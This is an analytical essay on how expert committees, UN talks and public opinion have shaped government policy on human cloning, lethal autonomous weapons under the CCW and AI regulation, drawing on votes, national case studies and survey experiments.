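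President Bush had supported the House bill. In November 2001 he created the President's Council on Bioethics and appointed Leon Kass as its chairman. Kass was an ethicist who had argued that people's revulsion at cloning was itself a reason to forbid it. In April 2002 Bush publicly urged the Senate to ban all human cloning. The council reported three months later, in July. Its members unanimously opposed reproductive cloning but split over cloning for research. Ten favoured a four-year moratorium on research cloning, and seven would have allowed it under regulation.

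Bush had taken his position before the council existed, so its advice cannot have caused it. The council did not sway the Senate either. One group of senators backed a bill to ban all cloning and another backed a bill to ban only reproductive cloning, but neither could get the 60 votes needed to end debate. Neither group took up the moratorium as a compromise. In June 2002 Senator Sam Brownback, who led the supporters of a total ban, could not get a vote on an amendment against patenting human clones, according to The Scientist's *Cloning ban delayed*. The House passed a total ban again in 2003 but passed no cloning bill in the 2005–2006 Congress, according to the National Institutes of Health. Congress has never banned human cloning of any kind.

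### What the successful committees had in common

A review date written into law made the most difference in Australia. Howard's government did not want to reopen the question in 2005, but the law required it to appoint reviewers, and it could reject their advice only in public. The state governments also had a say in choosing the reviewers, which made it harder for the cabinet to appoint only defenders of the 2002 ban. One opposing group, the Queensland Bioethics Centre, blamed the states' involvement for what it saw as a lack of diverse views on the committee.

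A scheduled review doesn't guarantee change. Australia's 2006 amendments required another review, which began in December 2010, according to the Legislation Review Committee's *Report of the Independent Review* (2011). Parliament left research cloning legal under licence and reproductive cloning banned. A scheduled review isn't always necessary for change, either. Britain had none, but its 1990 law let ministers easily act on advice by regulation.

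Free votes helped in both countries because party discipline would otherwise have decided the result. American parties have much less control over how their members vote, so the difficulty in Congress was getting a bill through two chambers with different majorities. In the Senate, leaders and a determined minority could keep a bill from a final vote. Governments can also follow advice without a free vote. Japan's delegate later told the UN that Japan had decided in July 2004 to permit research cloning under strict conditions, after a committee of experts had considered it. The Dutch government's changes of position on autonomous weapons also followed expert advice.

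The effect of who sits on a committee is less clear. Bush picked Kass, who shared his views, as chairman, but most of the council preferred a moratorium to the permanent ban Bush wanted. Unanimity may have mattered more. Donaldson's and Lockhart's groups each gave their parliament one proposal to accept or reject, while Kass's council gave the Senate majority and minority views that matched the division among senators.

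The existing law also affected how much each side needed a decision. In Australia research cloning was a crime, so its supporters had to win a vote, and the Lockhart recommendations gave them a text to vote on. In the United States it was legal if privately funded, so its supporters could tolerate deadlock and had little reason to accept the council's moratorium.

These are only a few cases, and some governments may appoint committees because they are already considering changing their policy, as Britain's probably was. Australia is better evidence that advice can have an independent effect, because its cabinet opposed the change both before and after receiving the committee's advice. Even in Australia, the committee's influence depended on the backbenchers who took up its proposals.

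### How the UN talks failed

In August 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they expected governments to agree quickly on the ban that everyone wanted. Some doctors were already announcing plans to clone a baby. The General Assembly set up a committee that December to prepare the negotiations.

Costa Rica, the United States and others wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too. They argued that banning only reproductive cloning would imply that governments accepted creating and destroying embryos for research. They also argued that such a ban would be hard to enforce, because once a laboratory had cloned an embryo, inspectors could do little to stop someone from implanting it.

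Britain, China, Japan and others would not sign a treaty that made their own research illegal. Negotiators suggested leaving the definition of "human being" to each country, as the Council of Europe had done. According to Arsanjani, a lawyer in the UN's legal office, supporters of the wider ban rejected this because it would have allowed research cloning to continue.

By autumn 2003 there were two rival drafts. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 sponsors for the wider ban and 14 for the narrower one. Ten states that had sponsored the original French and German resolution had by then turned against its approach, including Italy, Portugal, Spain and Nigeria. They still opposed cloning babies, but preferred the wider ban once it was on offer.

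On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the UN debate on human cloning for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France, Germany, Britain and China voted to postpone, while the United States and Costa Rica voted against. Most supporters of the narrower ban evidently preferred delay to a vote they might lose. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

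Arsanjani suggests that the delay also left time for the 2004 American presidential election, after which a new president might have dropped the demand for a wider ban. Bush won re-election on 2 November. On 19 November the negotiators gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a non-binding declaration instead.

Governments disagreed even about what the declaration meant. It asked them to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Some governments thought this left them free to decide that research cloning was compatible with human dignity, while others read it as a call for a total ban. Belgium proposed replacing the paragraph and lost by 52 votes to 55, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Singapore's delegate said that those who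 wanted to ban research cloning had "hijacked" a concern that everyone shared. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

Germany voted for the UN declaration on human cloning and France voted against it. The two had agreed on tactics in 2001 without having to agree about research. German law already made it a crime to create embryos for research, and in February 2003 the German parliament called for a worldwide ban on all cloning of human embryos. Germany could therefore accept the declaration whether or not it was read as banning research cloning, although its delegate said that this was "not a day to celebrate". France said that it could not support a text that might be read as banning research cloning, even though it had banned such cloning at home in August 2004. The two governments had similar laws and seem to have disagreed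 mainly about what the UN should ask of other countries.

The vote did not reliably reflect national policy in other cases either. Canada and Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration. Norway's delegate objected to adopting it without consensus (United Nations, 2005). Spain changed sides twice. It sponsored the French and German resolution in 2001, sponsored the wider ban in 2003, and voted against the declaration in 2005. The last change followed the election of a socialist government in 2004, which suggests that the change of leaders mattered more than the UN debates.

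Neither scientific advice nor the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning had much effect on governments that disagreed with it. In 2003 a network of science academies advised the negotiators to ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning legal. The academies could explain the technique and its risks, but the negotiators were divided over whether an early embryo deserves protection. Britain, Japan and South Korea said the declaration would not change their policies. Australia, which voted for it, legalised research cloning 21 months later. There is still no worldwide treaty against cloning a baby, though no government in the talks defended doing so.

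## Which governments have moved on autonomous weapons, and why is there no treaty?

The UN gave up on a cloning treaty after three years, but governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and agreed in November 2026 to continue until 2028. Since the talks began, about 130 governments, including the Netherlands and Austria, have come to support binding rules. China has backed a ban so narrow that China would give up little. The United States and Russia still oppose a binding treaty, and either can block one in Geneva because the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which requires consensus. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of landmines did, but so far they have stayed in the CCW.

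An autonomous weapon is programmed with a target profile, such as the signal of an air-defence radar or the heat and shape of a tank, and launched towards an area. Software compares sensor readings with the profile and attacks when the match is close enough, without anyone approving the particular target. Militaries have used simple versions for decades. Guns that defend warships can shoot down incoming missiles on their own once the crew has switched them on, and Israel has sold a drone that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it. Newer software extends the method to vehicles and people in cluttered places, where mistakes are more likely.

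### The talks from 2013 to 2026

Human rights and disarmament groups launched the campaign for a ban in April 2013. That November the CCW's members agreed to hold informal talks, which began in May 2014. After three rounds they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member, which first met in November 2017. Most of its mandates have lasted two years, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

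None of these mandates has committed governments to a treaty. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, the first of which is that the laws of war apply to these weapons. For 2020 and 2021 members gave it twenty days of meetings to work on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that could cover a treaty or a code of conduct. Human Rights Watch (2021) described the review conference of December 2021 as the widely accepted deadline for starting negotiations or choosing another forum. Governments did neither, and in November 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argued that some governments wanted such a long mandate to keep the General Assembly from taking up the subject.

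The Netherlands, which chaired the group from 2024, drafted the elements as a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2026 the CCW's members reached consensus on a report, which the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, welcomed as an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The supporters had given up a good deal to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down, but also noted that a record number of states now wanted negotiations.

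There were two proposals for the next mandate before the November conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of those talks (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Most members backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year.

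Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. Løvold had reported the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), that diplomats expected trouble over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". A new draft on Friday used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seem to have understood. The supporters then gave up the word "protocol" as well and settled for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

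States asked the group to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and will decide whether it should be binding once they have a draft. According to JURIST, the Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. The task does go further than before, because the group must now draft an instrument rather than only its elements. But any member can still block the result in 2028, as it could have in 2021 or 2026.

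### What the count of 98 measures

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument midway through the conference. JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a looser test than the campaign's headline suggests. Some of them may belong at step 1 of the position scale rather than step 2.

The campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, makes such counts by following the meetings and recording what governments say, alone or through a group. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 in September 2026. Of the 30 new supporters, 26 declared their support in March, when the African members made a joint statement, and four joined a statement that Brazil read out on behalf of 47 countries.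 Group statements are real commitments, but a government can join one without having thought much about the question, and a single statement can add many states to the count.

The same organisation counts 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. The figure is higher than 98, probably because it includes statements made since the monitoring began, not just those made that week in Geneva. News agencies reported about 100 states in favour.

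Support is also thinner among the governments most active in the talks. Automated Decision Research looked at the 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the March 2026 session. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. A majority of all members can therefore support an instrument even when only half of the most active ones do.

### The votes in the General Assembly

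Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly every year since 2023. States vote first in the disarmament committee, in October or November, and then in the full Assembly, usually in December. The table below shows votes for, votes against and abstentions, except for 2026, where it shows only the votes in favour in the committee on 29 October.

| Year | Committee | Full Assembly |
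|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | |

Vote totals depend heavily on which states attend. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that in 2024 five states, including Botswana and Grenada, did not vote yes in committee but did in the Assembly. That alone raised the total from 161 to 166, so a change of five or ten votes between years means very little, and the states that changed sides are more informative.

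In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee, and China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations. In 2024 India moved from voting against to abstaining, North Korea moved from abstaining to voting against, and Mali and Niger stopped voting against. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which had not objected in 2023, abstained. All of them except Romania border Russia or Belarus. In 2025 the three Baltic states and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty, and Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The abstentions may have been an early sign of growing wariness of any new limit on weapons. If so, it didn't last in every case, because the Assembly recorded only seven abstentions in 2025, down from fifteen the year before.

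The United States did reverse its position. It voted for the resolution in 2023, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) records, and again in 2024. In 2025 it voted against, along with Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and Burundi joined them in the full Assembly vote.

The text had changed a little in between. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up talks in New York. The 2025 one, according to the UN General Assembly draft, called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A government opposed to a treaty could object to those words. But Stop Killer Robots called the resolution modest and regretted that it ordered no further consultations in New York (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole change.

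The United States also opposed other texts that autumn. The committee approved a general resolution on military uses of AI by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A resolution on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons passed by 118 votes to 9, with France and Britain also against, the United Nations reported. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international control of AI. These positions suggest that the new administration was following a general policy on AI and the UN, rather than a new judgement about autonomous weapons.

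### How four governments reached their positions

The Dutch case is the best evidence in this field for the influence of advisory bodies. In 2015 two standing bodies, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*. They thought that weapons wholly beyond human control were unlikely to appear for decades. They also thought a person could control an autonomous weapon in the "wider loop", by deciding when and where to use it with enough knowledge of the weapon, the target and the surroundings. They advised against a moratorium and recommended that the government ask for new advice in five years. The government accepted the report in 2016 and did not press for a ban.

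In December 2021 the same bodies published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*. This time they recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and binding rules for partly autonomous ones, preferably in a CCW protocol. They also advised the Netherlands to invest more in autonomous systems that complied with those rules. The government accepted the main recommendations in 2022 and moved from step 1 to step 2.

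The government followed its advisers towards caution in 2016 and towards a treaty in 2022. This is much stronger evidence that the advice mattered than a single report followed by a single decision would be. Mark Rutte was prime minister both times, so a change of leader is an unlikely cause, though the 2022 decision came from a coalition only months old. But the advisers and ministers may have been responding to the same developments, since autonomous weapons had come closer to use and by 2021 many other governments were calling for binding rules. As in Australia, where the cloning laws required a review, the Dutch government had to reconsider its position at a date fixed in advance. Unlike the Australian cabinet, Dutch ministers were also willing to act on the reviewers' findings.

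Austria moved earlier and by a different route. In April 2018 it joined the governments calling for a ban, 26 in all by the campaign's count, and in August it proposed with Brazil and Chile that the CCW open negotiations. It has since sponsored the General Assembly resolutions and held an international conference on the subject in Vienna in 2024. It can't have been following a majority, since only about an eighth of the world's governments were calling for a ban when it moved. It gave up little, because it is outside NATO and has no large programme of such weapons. Petrova's account of early supporters of the landmine ban, which stresses their wish to lead and be praised for it, fits Austria well. Austria had also drafted the landmine treaty, so its diplomats knew how such a process works. Belgium, the first country to ban mines, followed a similar path through its parliament, which asked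 the government in July 2018 to work for a ban. By October 2026 Belgium was among the seven states proposing treaty talks.

China supports only a limited ban on autonomous weapons. In 2016 it said it favoured a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers. At the expert meeting of April 2018, where the vast majority of states wanted negotiations to begin, it announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots recorded the announcement as a first. But China added that the ban should cover only use, which left it free to develop and produce the weapons.

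China had also defined the weapons so narrowly that it excluded almost everything an army might buy. Under its working paper, a weapon had to be lethal, operate without human involvement throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately whatever the conditions, and learn by itself in ways that went beyond what people expected. No commander would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the definition. Around the time of the announcement, the Chinese air force was organising a competition for swarms of autonomous drones.

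By 2023 China said it would support a binding instrument once governments had reached a common understanding on definitions and "conditions are ripe", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. It abstained in the Assembly votes in 2023 and 2024. On the position scale China has been at step 2 for a rule of its own design, and perhaps at step 1 for the rule that most supporters want. This record fits the explanation that governments accept bans when they give up little. China also had a diplomatic motive, since it could present itself as more responsible than the United States without restricting its own programmes. Nothing in its position suggests that other governments' support has moved it.

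In November 2012 the United States published the first detailed national policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before fielding. A January 2023 revision kept the phrase and the reviews, added the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and set up a working group to advise on approvals.

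In February 2023, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. More than fifty states had endorsed the voluntary declaration by the end of 2024. It asks them, for example, to test military AI thoroughly and to make sure they can switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration gave allies an alternative to a treaty. At the review conference of November 2026, the United States again preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST.

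Obama, Biden and Trump officials have all opposed a binding ban on autonomous weapons, although their parties have repeatedly reversed each other's landmine policy. The most likely reason is the weapons' perceived military value. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger forces. No president has faced the choice Clinton faced over blinding lasers, which senior officers saw little use for. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution, and the change of president explains that vote much better than military advice does. The country then accepted two more years of talks, so the vote did not clearly move it a whole step.

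### The objectors' reasons

Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. Whatever weapons armies use, the laws of war already require them to tell soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Both governments say a special ban is unnecessary because any weapon that cannot meet these rules is already illegal. In 2018 the United States also argued that autonomy could save civilians, because guidance software can hit a target more precisely than a tired soldier. In 2023 it joined six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, in proposing draft articles that mostly spelled out what the existing rules mean for autonomous weapons.

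Russia said in a 2024 working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents of binding measures. India voted against the 2023 resolution because it thought that a treaty was premature and that the subject belonged in the CCW, not the Assembly.

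The argument from existing law is serious, and it resembles the American defence of blinding lasers in the 1990s. Its weakness is that the rules assume a person judging a particular attack. A commander who launches a weapon that will choose its target an hour later, in a large area, can't judge whether a civilian bus will be beside it. The existing rules don't specify how much the commander must know, or how large an area and how long a delay are allowed. Most governments at the conference maintained that the law was not written for such weapons. Supporters of new rules would ban weapons that nobody can meaningfully control and limit the time, area and targets of the rest, which is usually called a two-tier approach.

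Objectors would lose little by signing a treaty that merely restated existing law, so their resistance suggests they expect it to do more. That expectation is reasonable, because negotiators would have to choose numbers and definitions, and each choice would favour some armies over others. Compliance is also hard to check. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a software change can remove a drone's need for an operator's approval overnight. A government that obeyed the treaty would have to trust that its rivals had not made that change.

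Governments also disagree about which weapons a treaty should cover. A treaty on any weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action would include ship defences that many navies already own, while China's proposal to cover only weapons beyond human control would include almost nothing. Campaigners also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, including some that a human supervises (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Most treaty supporters want the standard to be "meaningful human control", but the United States prefers "judgment", which allows the human decision to come earlier and cover more.

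### More supporters than the landmine ban had, and no treaty

The landmine ban had 50 supporters when Canada launched the Ottawa process in October 1996. A treaty on autonomous weapons has two to three times as many supporters but has not been written, so the number of supporters evidently does not determine when governments write a treaty.

The consensus rule explains what happened in Geneva in November, but it can't be the only reason there is no treaty. Human Rights Watch also blames the lack of deadlines and of a common purpose among members, some of whom attend mainly to slow the talks down. And members don't need consensus to start negotiations. Under the convention, any state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of members (at least 65) agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). By September, 70 members had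 said they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. The conference would still have to adopt the protocol, which members have always done by consensus.

The other reason is that supporters have not used the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, to open negotiations. They have instead passed mild resolutions that defer the question to the CCW, which get more than 150 votes a year because they don't ask for a treaty. A resolution that opened negotiations in New York would lose some of those votes, probably including those of several of the 47 governments that have spoken for negotiating "within the CCW". Many supporters care more about including the main military powers in a treaty than about getting one soon.

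A treaty without the major military powers is harder to justify for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. Most signatories of the Ottawa Treaty had mines in their soil or their stockpiles, so the treaty did some good even without the United States, Russia and China. Only a few countries build advanced autonomous weapons, and several of them object to a treaty, so one among the rest would restrict weapons that most of its members don't have. Campaigners answer that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even for states that never sign, and the American record on landmines since 1997 gives that some support. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since abandoned the landmine ban, which shows how quickly governments can drop such a rule when they feel threatened.

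War has meanwhile made autonomous weapons more valuable. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) links the demand for a treaty to the growing use of these weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. The same fighting gives armies a reason to refuse one. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that loses its link usually misses. Software that can finish the attack without the pilot solves this problem. In the common version of this software, the pilot still picks the target and the software only follows it, so the drone may not count as autonomous. But letting the drone find another target when it loses the first is a small next step with obvious military appeal. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them, and it may already be too late to do the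 same with autonomous weapons.

No government has yet invited states to finish a treaty by a fixed date without the objectors, as Canada did for landmines. Austria has organised conferences and resolutions but has not taken that step. The Netherlands, which did most to produce the text, had chaired the CCW group and so had reason to keep working there. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states serious about binding rules would have to look elsewhere. The expert group will start work on its new instrument in 2027 under the same consensus rule as before.

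## Does public opinion move governments?

Public opinion rarely explains when a government changes its stance on a weapon. In most countries where pollsters have asked, more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them, yet their governments range from sponsors of a treaty to its firmest opponents. Opinion matters more when many voters care about the issue. Polls in 2025 found broad support for rules on AI in the United States, Britain and the EU, but gave much less evidence of how many people would change their vote over the issue.

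### How opinion could reach a government

Public opinion can move governments through elections, because a government may change course if it fears being voted out. This works only if enough people would switch parties over the issue. Suppose 70 per cent of voters favour a ban and 30 per cent oppose it, but only one in a hundred supporters would switch, compared with one in ten opponents. A government that brings in the ban gains at most 0.7 per cent of the electorate and risks losing 3 per cent, so ignoring the majority is safer.

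Politicians can also use polls to justify decisions they reached for other reasons. A legislator who favours a ban, for example, can show a favourable poll to nervous colleagues. Critics of Australia's cloning reviewers complained about a similar use of polls.

Governments can also shape public opinion. Most people know little about weapons policy and take cues from leaders they trust. A government that has persuaded the public can then cite polls as its reason for acting. A poll taken after a government announces its position is therefore poor evidence of why it took that position.

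### How often policy follows the majority

*The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, 2018) compares public opinion on 20 specific policies with the policies in place in 31 European countries. The more people supported a policy, the more likely their country was to have it, and in two-thirds of cases the policy in place had majority support. Electoral systems and federalism made no detectable difference.

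American results are weaker. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66 per cent of the time, but earlier studies found that specific policies matched it only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce on a yes-or-no question. Laws can fail to match opinion even when most legislators vote as their constituents want, because a bill also has to get past committees, a second chamber and a possible veto.

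These figures don't measure what share of policies public opinion caused. Rasmussen and colleagues measured opinion and policy at the same time, and point out that citizens may have adopted their leaders' views. A policy can also match majority opinion because it has been in place for decades and people have got used to it.

American research suggests that policy follows the majority more often on issues that people care about. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a study of seven prominent health and immigration policies in the American states, found that states were also more likely to move towards the majority when it was larger. The study took account of each state's past policy, so it comes closer to explaining policy changes than a comparison at a single point in time would. But it covers only issues that were already prominent, so it doesn't show that a large majority can move a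 government on an obscure one. The public has paid little attention to most weapons questions, so the size of the majority probably matters less there.

### The thermostat

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When policy falls short of what people want, they ask for more. Once they get more, they ask for less. In symbols:

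R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, and P is the amount it has. R is the difference between them, which pollsters try to measure by asking whether the government should do more or less. Suppose people want regulation at 60 on some scale of strictness and the current level is 40. R is then 20, and polls show strong demand for more. If the government raises the level to 55, R drops to 5. The public still wants 60, but support for regulation appears to have collapsed in the polls.

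In the other half of the model, governments respond to R. When the public wants more regulation, governments add it, and demand for more then falls. A forecaster who saw support for "more rules" fall after a law passed could easily mistake satisfied voters for a backlash and predict repeal. Asking people whether they want to keep the law is a better way to judge the risk of repeal. If a government removes the rules, the model predicts that demand for them will return.

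The thermostatic model works only if people notice what the government is doing. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* argues that it fits issues on which the parties differ, because voters then expect policy to change when power changes hands, but not issues on which they expect the same policy from either party. American landmine policy is an awkward case. Presidents have reversed it along party lines, but few voters are likely to have followed the changes, so public opinion would have had little to respond to.

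### Landmines

Price judged in *Reversing the Gun Sights* that landmines did not decide any election. This matters most for Britain and France, where new governments moved towards a ban within weeks of winning in 1997, though voters had chosen them for other reasons.

Campaigners had made landmines an embarrassing weapon to defend. Britain's Labour Party could put a ban in its manifesto with little political risk, because no large group of voters was likely to punish it. Public opinion of this kind makes a ban easier to adopt but doesn't force a government to adopt one. It helps explain why governments that were already inclined to join a ban did so, but does little to explain why others refused.

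Finland is a harder test because it moved in the other direction. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Finnish voters and ministers the same reason to reconsider mines at the same time, so a rise in public support for mines after the invasion doesn't show whether voters led ministers or the reverse. The timing is more informative, because a change in public feeling in 2022 can't by itself explain a decision in April 2025. Politicians and former officials led the citizens' initiative for withdrawal, and Parliament approved it by a wide margin. Because the parties disagreed so little, voters had few ways to affect the outcome even if they cared.

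### Autonomous weapons

In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons. According to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61 per cent opposed their use in war and 22 per cent supported it. The table lists eight of the national results alongside what each government has since done.

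| Country | Support | Oppose | Government's later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 22% | 62% | Abstained on the 2024 UN resolution |
| Mexico | 28% | 64% | Proposed treaty talks in 2026 |
| Britain | 21% | 54% | Backed articles restating existing law |
| China | 32% | 60% | Supports a narrowly drawn ban on use |
| United States | 24% | 52% | Opposes a binding treaty |
| Brazil | 36% | 46% | Proposed treaty talks in 2026 |
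| Israel | 41% | 41% | Opposes binding rules |
| India | 50% | 37% | Calls a treaty premature |

The public was least hostile to the weapons in India and Israel, whose governments also resist a treaty. The rest of the table shows no such pattern. Brazilians were far less opposed than Britons or Americans, yet Brazil has pressed for a treaty and Britain and the United States have not. Whether a country is building the weapons predicts its position better than the polls do. The comparison is rough because Ipsos asked about using the weapons, not banning them, but a strong effect of opinion should still have been visible.

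These answers also change with the question. In 2013 Charli Carpenter found that about 55 per cent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz then ran an experiment in which support rose among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concluded that public opposition depends on context, and that it was therefore too early to argue that the weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard that campaigners take from the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war.

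In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), published on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that leading questions will produce almost any answer. Horowitz had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons, so nobody in his experiment read that they might malfunction or kill more civilians. Without any prompting, 48 per cent of his respondents opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure, which broadly matched Carpenter's own result. Horowitz replied that he had tested favourable arguments because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. He also suspected that many respondents had no settled opinion.

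Carpenter is more convincing on what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. Horowitz's design is more useful for forecasting, because a government that wants the weapons will make the arguments that design tests. Campaigners will make the opposite arguments, so his results show only part of how a real debate might go.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested which argument counts most. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander had to choose between a drone whose remote pilot picks the target and one whose software picks it. Different groups read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

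With no information on risk, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone. When the two drones carried equal risk, the odds of preferring it doubled, which implies that roughly 13 per cent chose it. When the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies roughly 60 per cent. A much larger safety advantage added little, so a substantial minority seems to have objected for reasons other than risk. Naming officers who would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

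In a separate sample, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong person at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one, which helps explain the result. Much of the opposition thus seems to rest on a belief about accuracy, which better software or confident claims from a defence ministry could change. *Mind over Metal*, a later study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

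Opposition may be firmer when people can compare several uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they killed people and how much they left to the machine. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but the public did not reject military AI as a whole. People who thought AI was generally beneficial were the most supportive, followed by those who favoured using military force. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. A government could therefore expand most military uses of AI without much public resistance, and a worsening threat would probably make that easier.

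### AI regulation

Polls show larger majorities on civilian AI rules than on autonomous weapons. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules differed little by party, at 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans.

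In Britain, a 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 per cent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. The European Commission's Eurobarometer, published in February 2025, found that 84 per cent of people in the EU thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, a statement so mild that it is hard to disagree with. Gallup's 80 per cent is the most impressive of the three figures because only its question included a drawback.

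In Washington, however, opponents of AI rules argue mainly that China will pull ahead, rather than that development will slow. The experiments on autonomous weapons suggest that support for the rules would fall if a survey question mentioned this argument, though not necessarily by as much as in those experiments.

None of these questions required people to rank AI against the cost of living, health care or immigration, and someone can sincerely want strict rules but still choose a party for its tax policy. The Trump administration rejected international control of AI at the UN that September despite Republican voters' support for domestic rules, though these are different questions. Because the two parties' voters hold such similar views, AI may also behave like the nonpartisan issues on which the thermostatic model fails, at least until party leaders give their supporters reasons to disagree.

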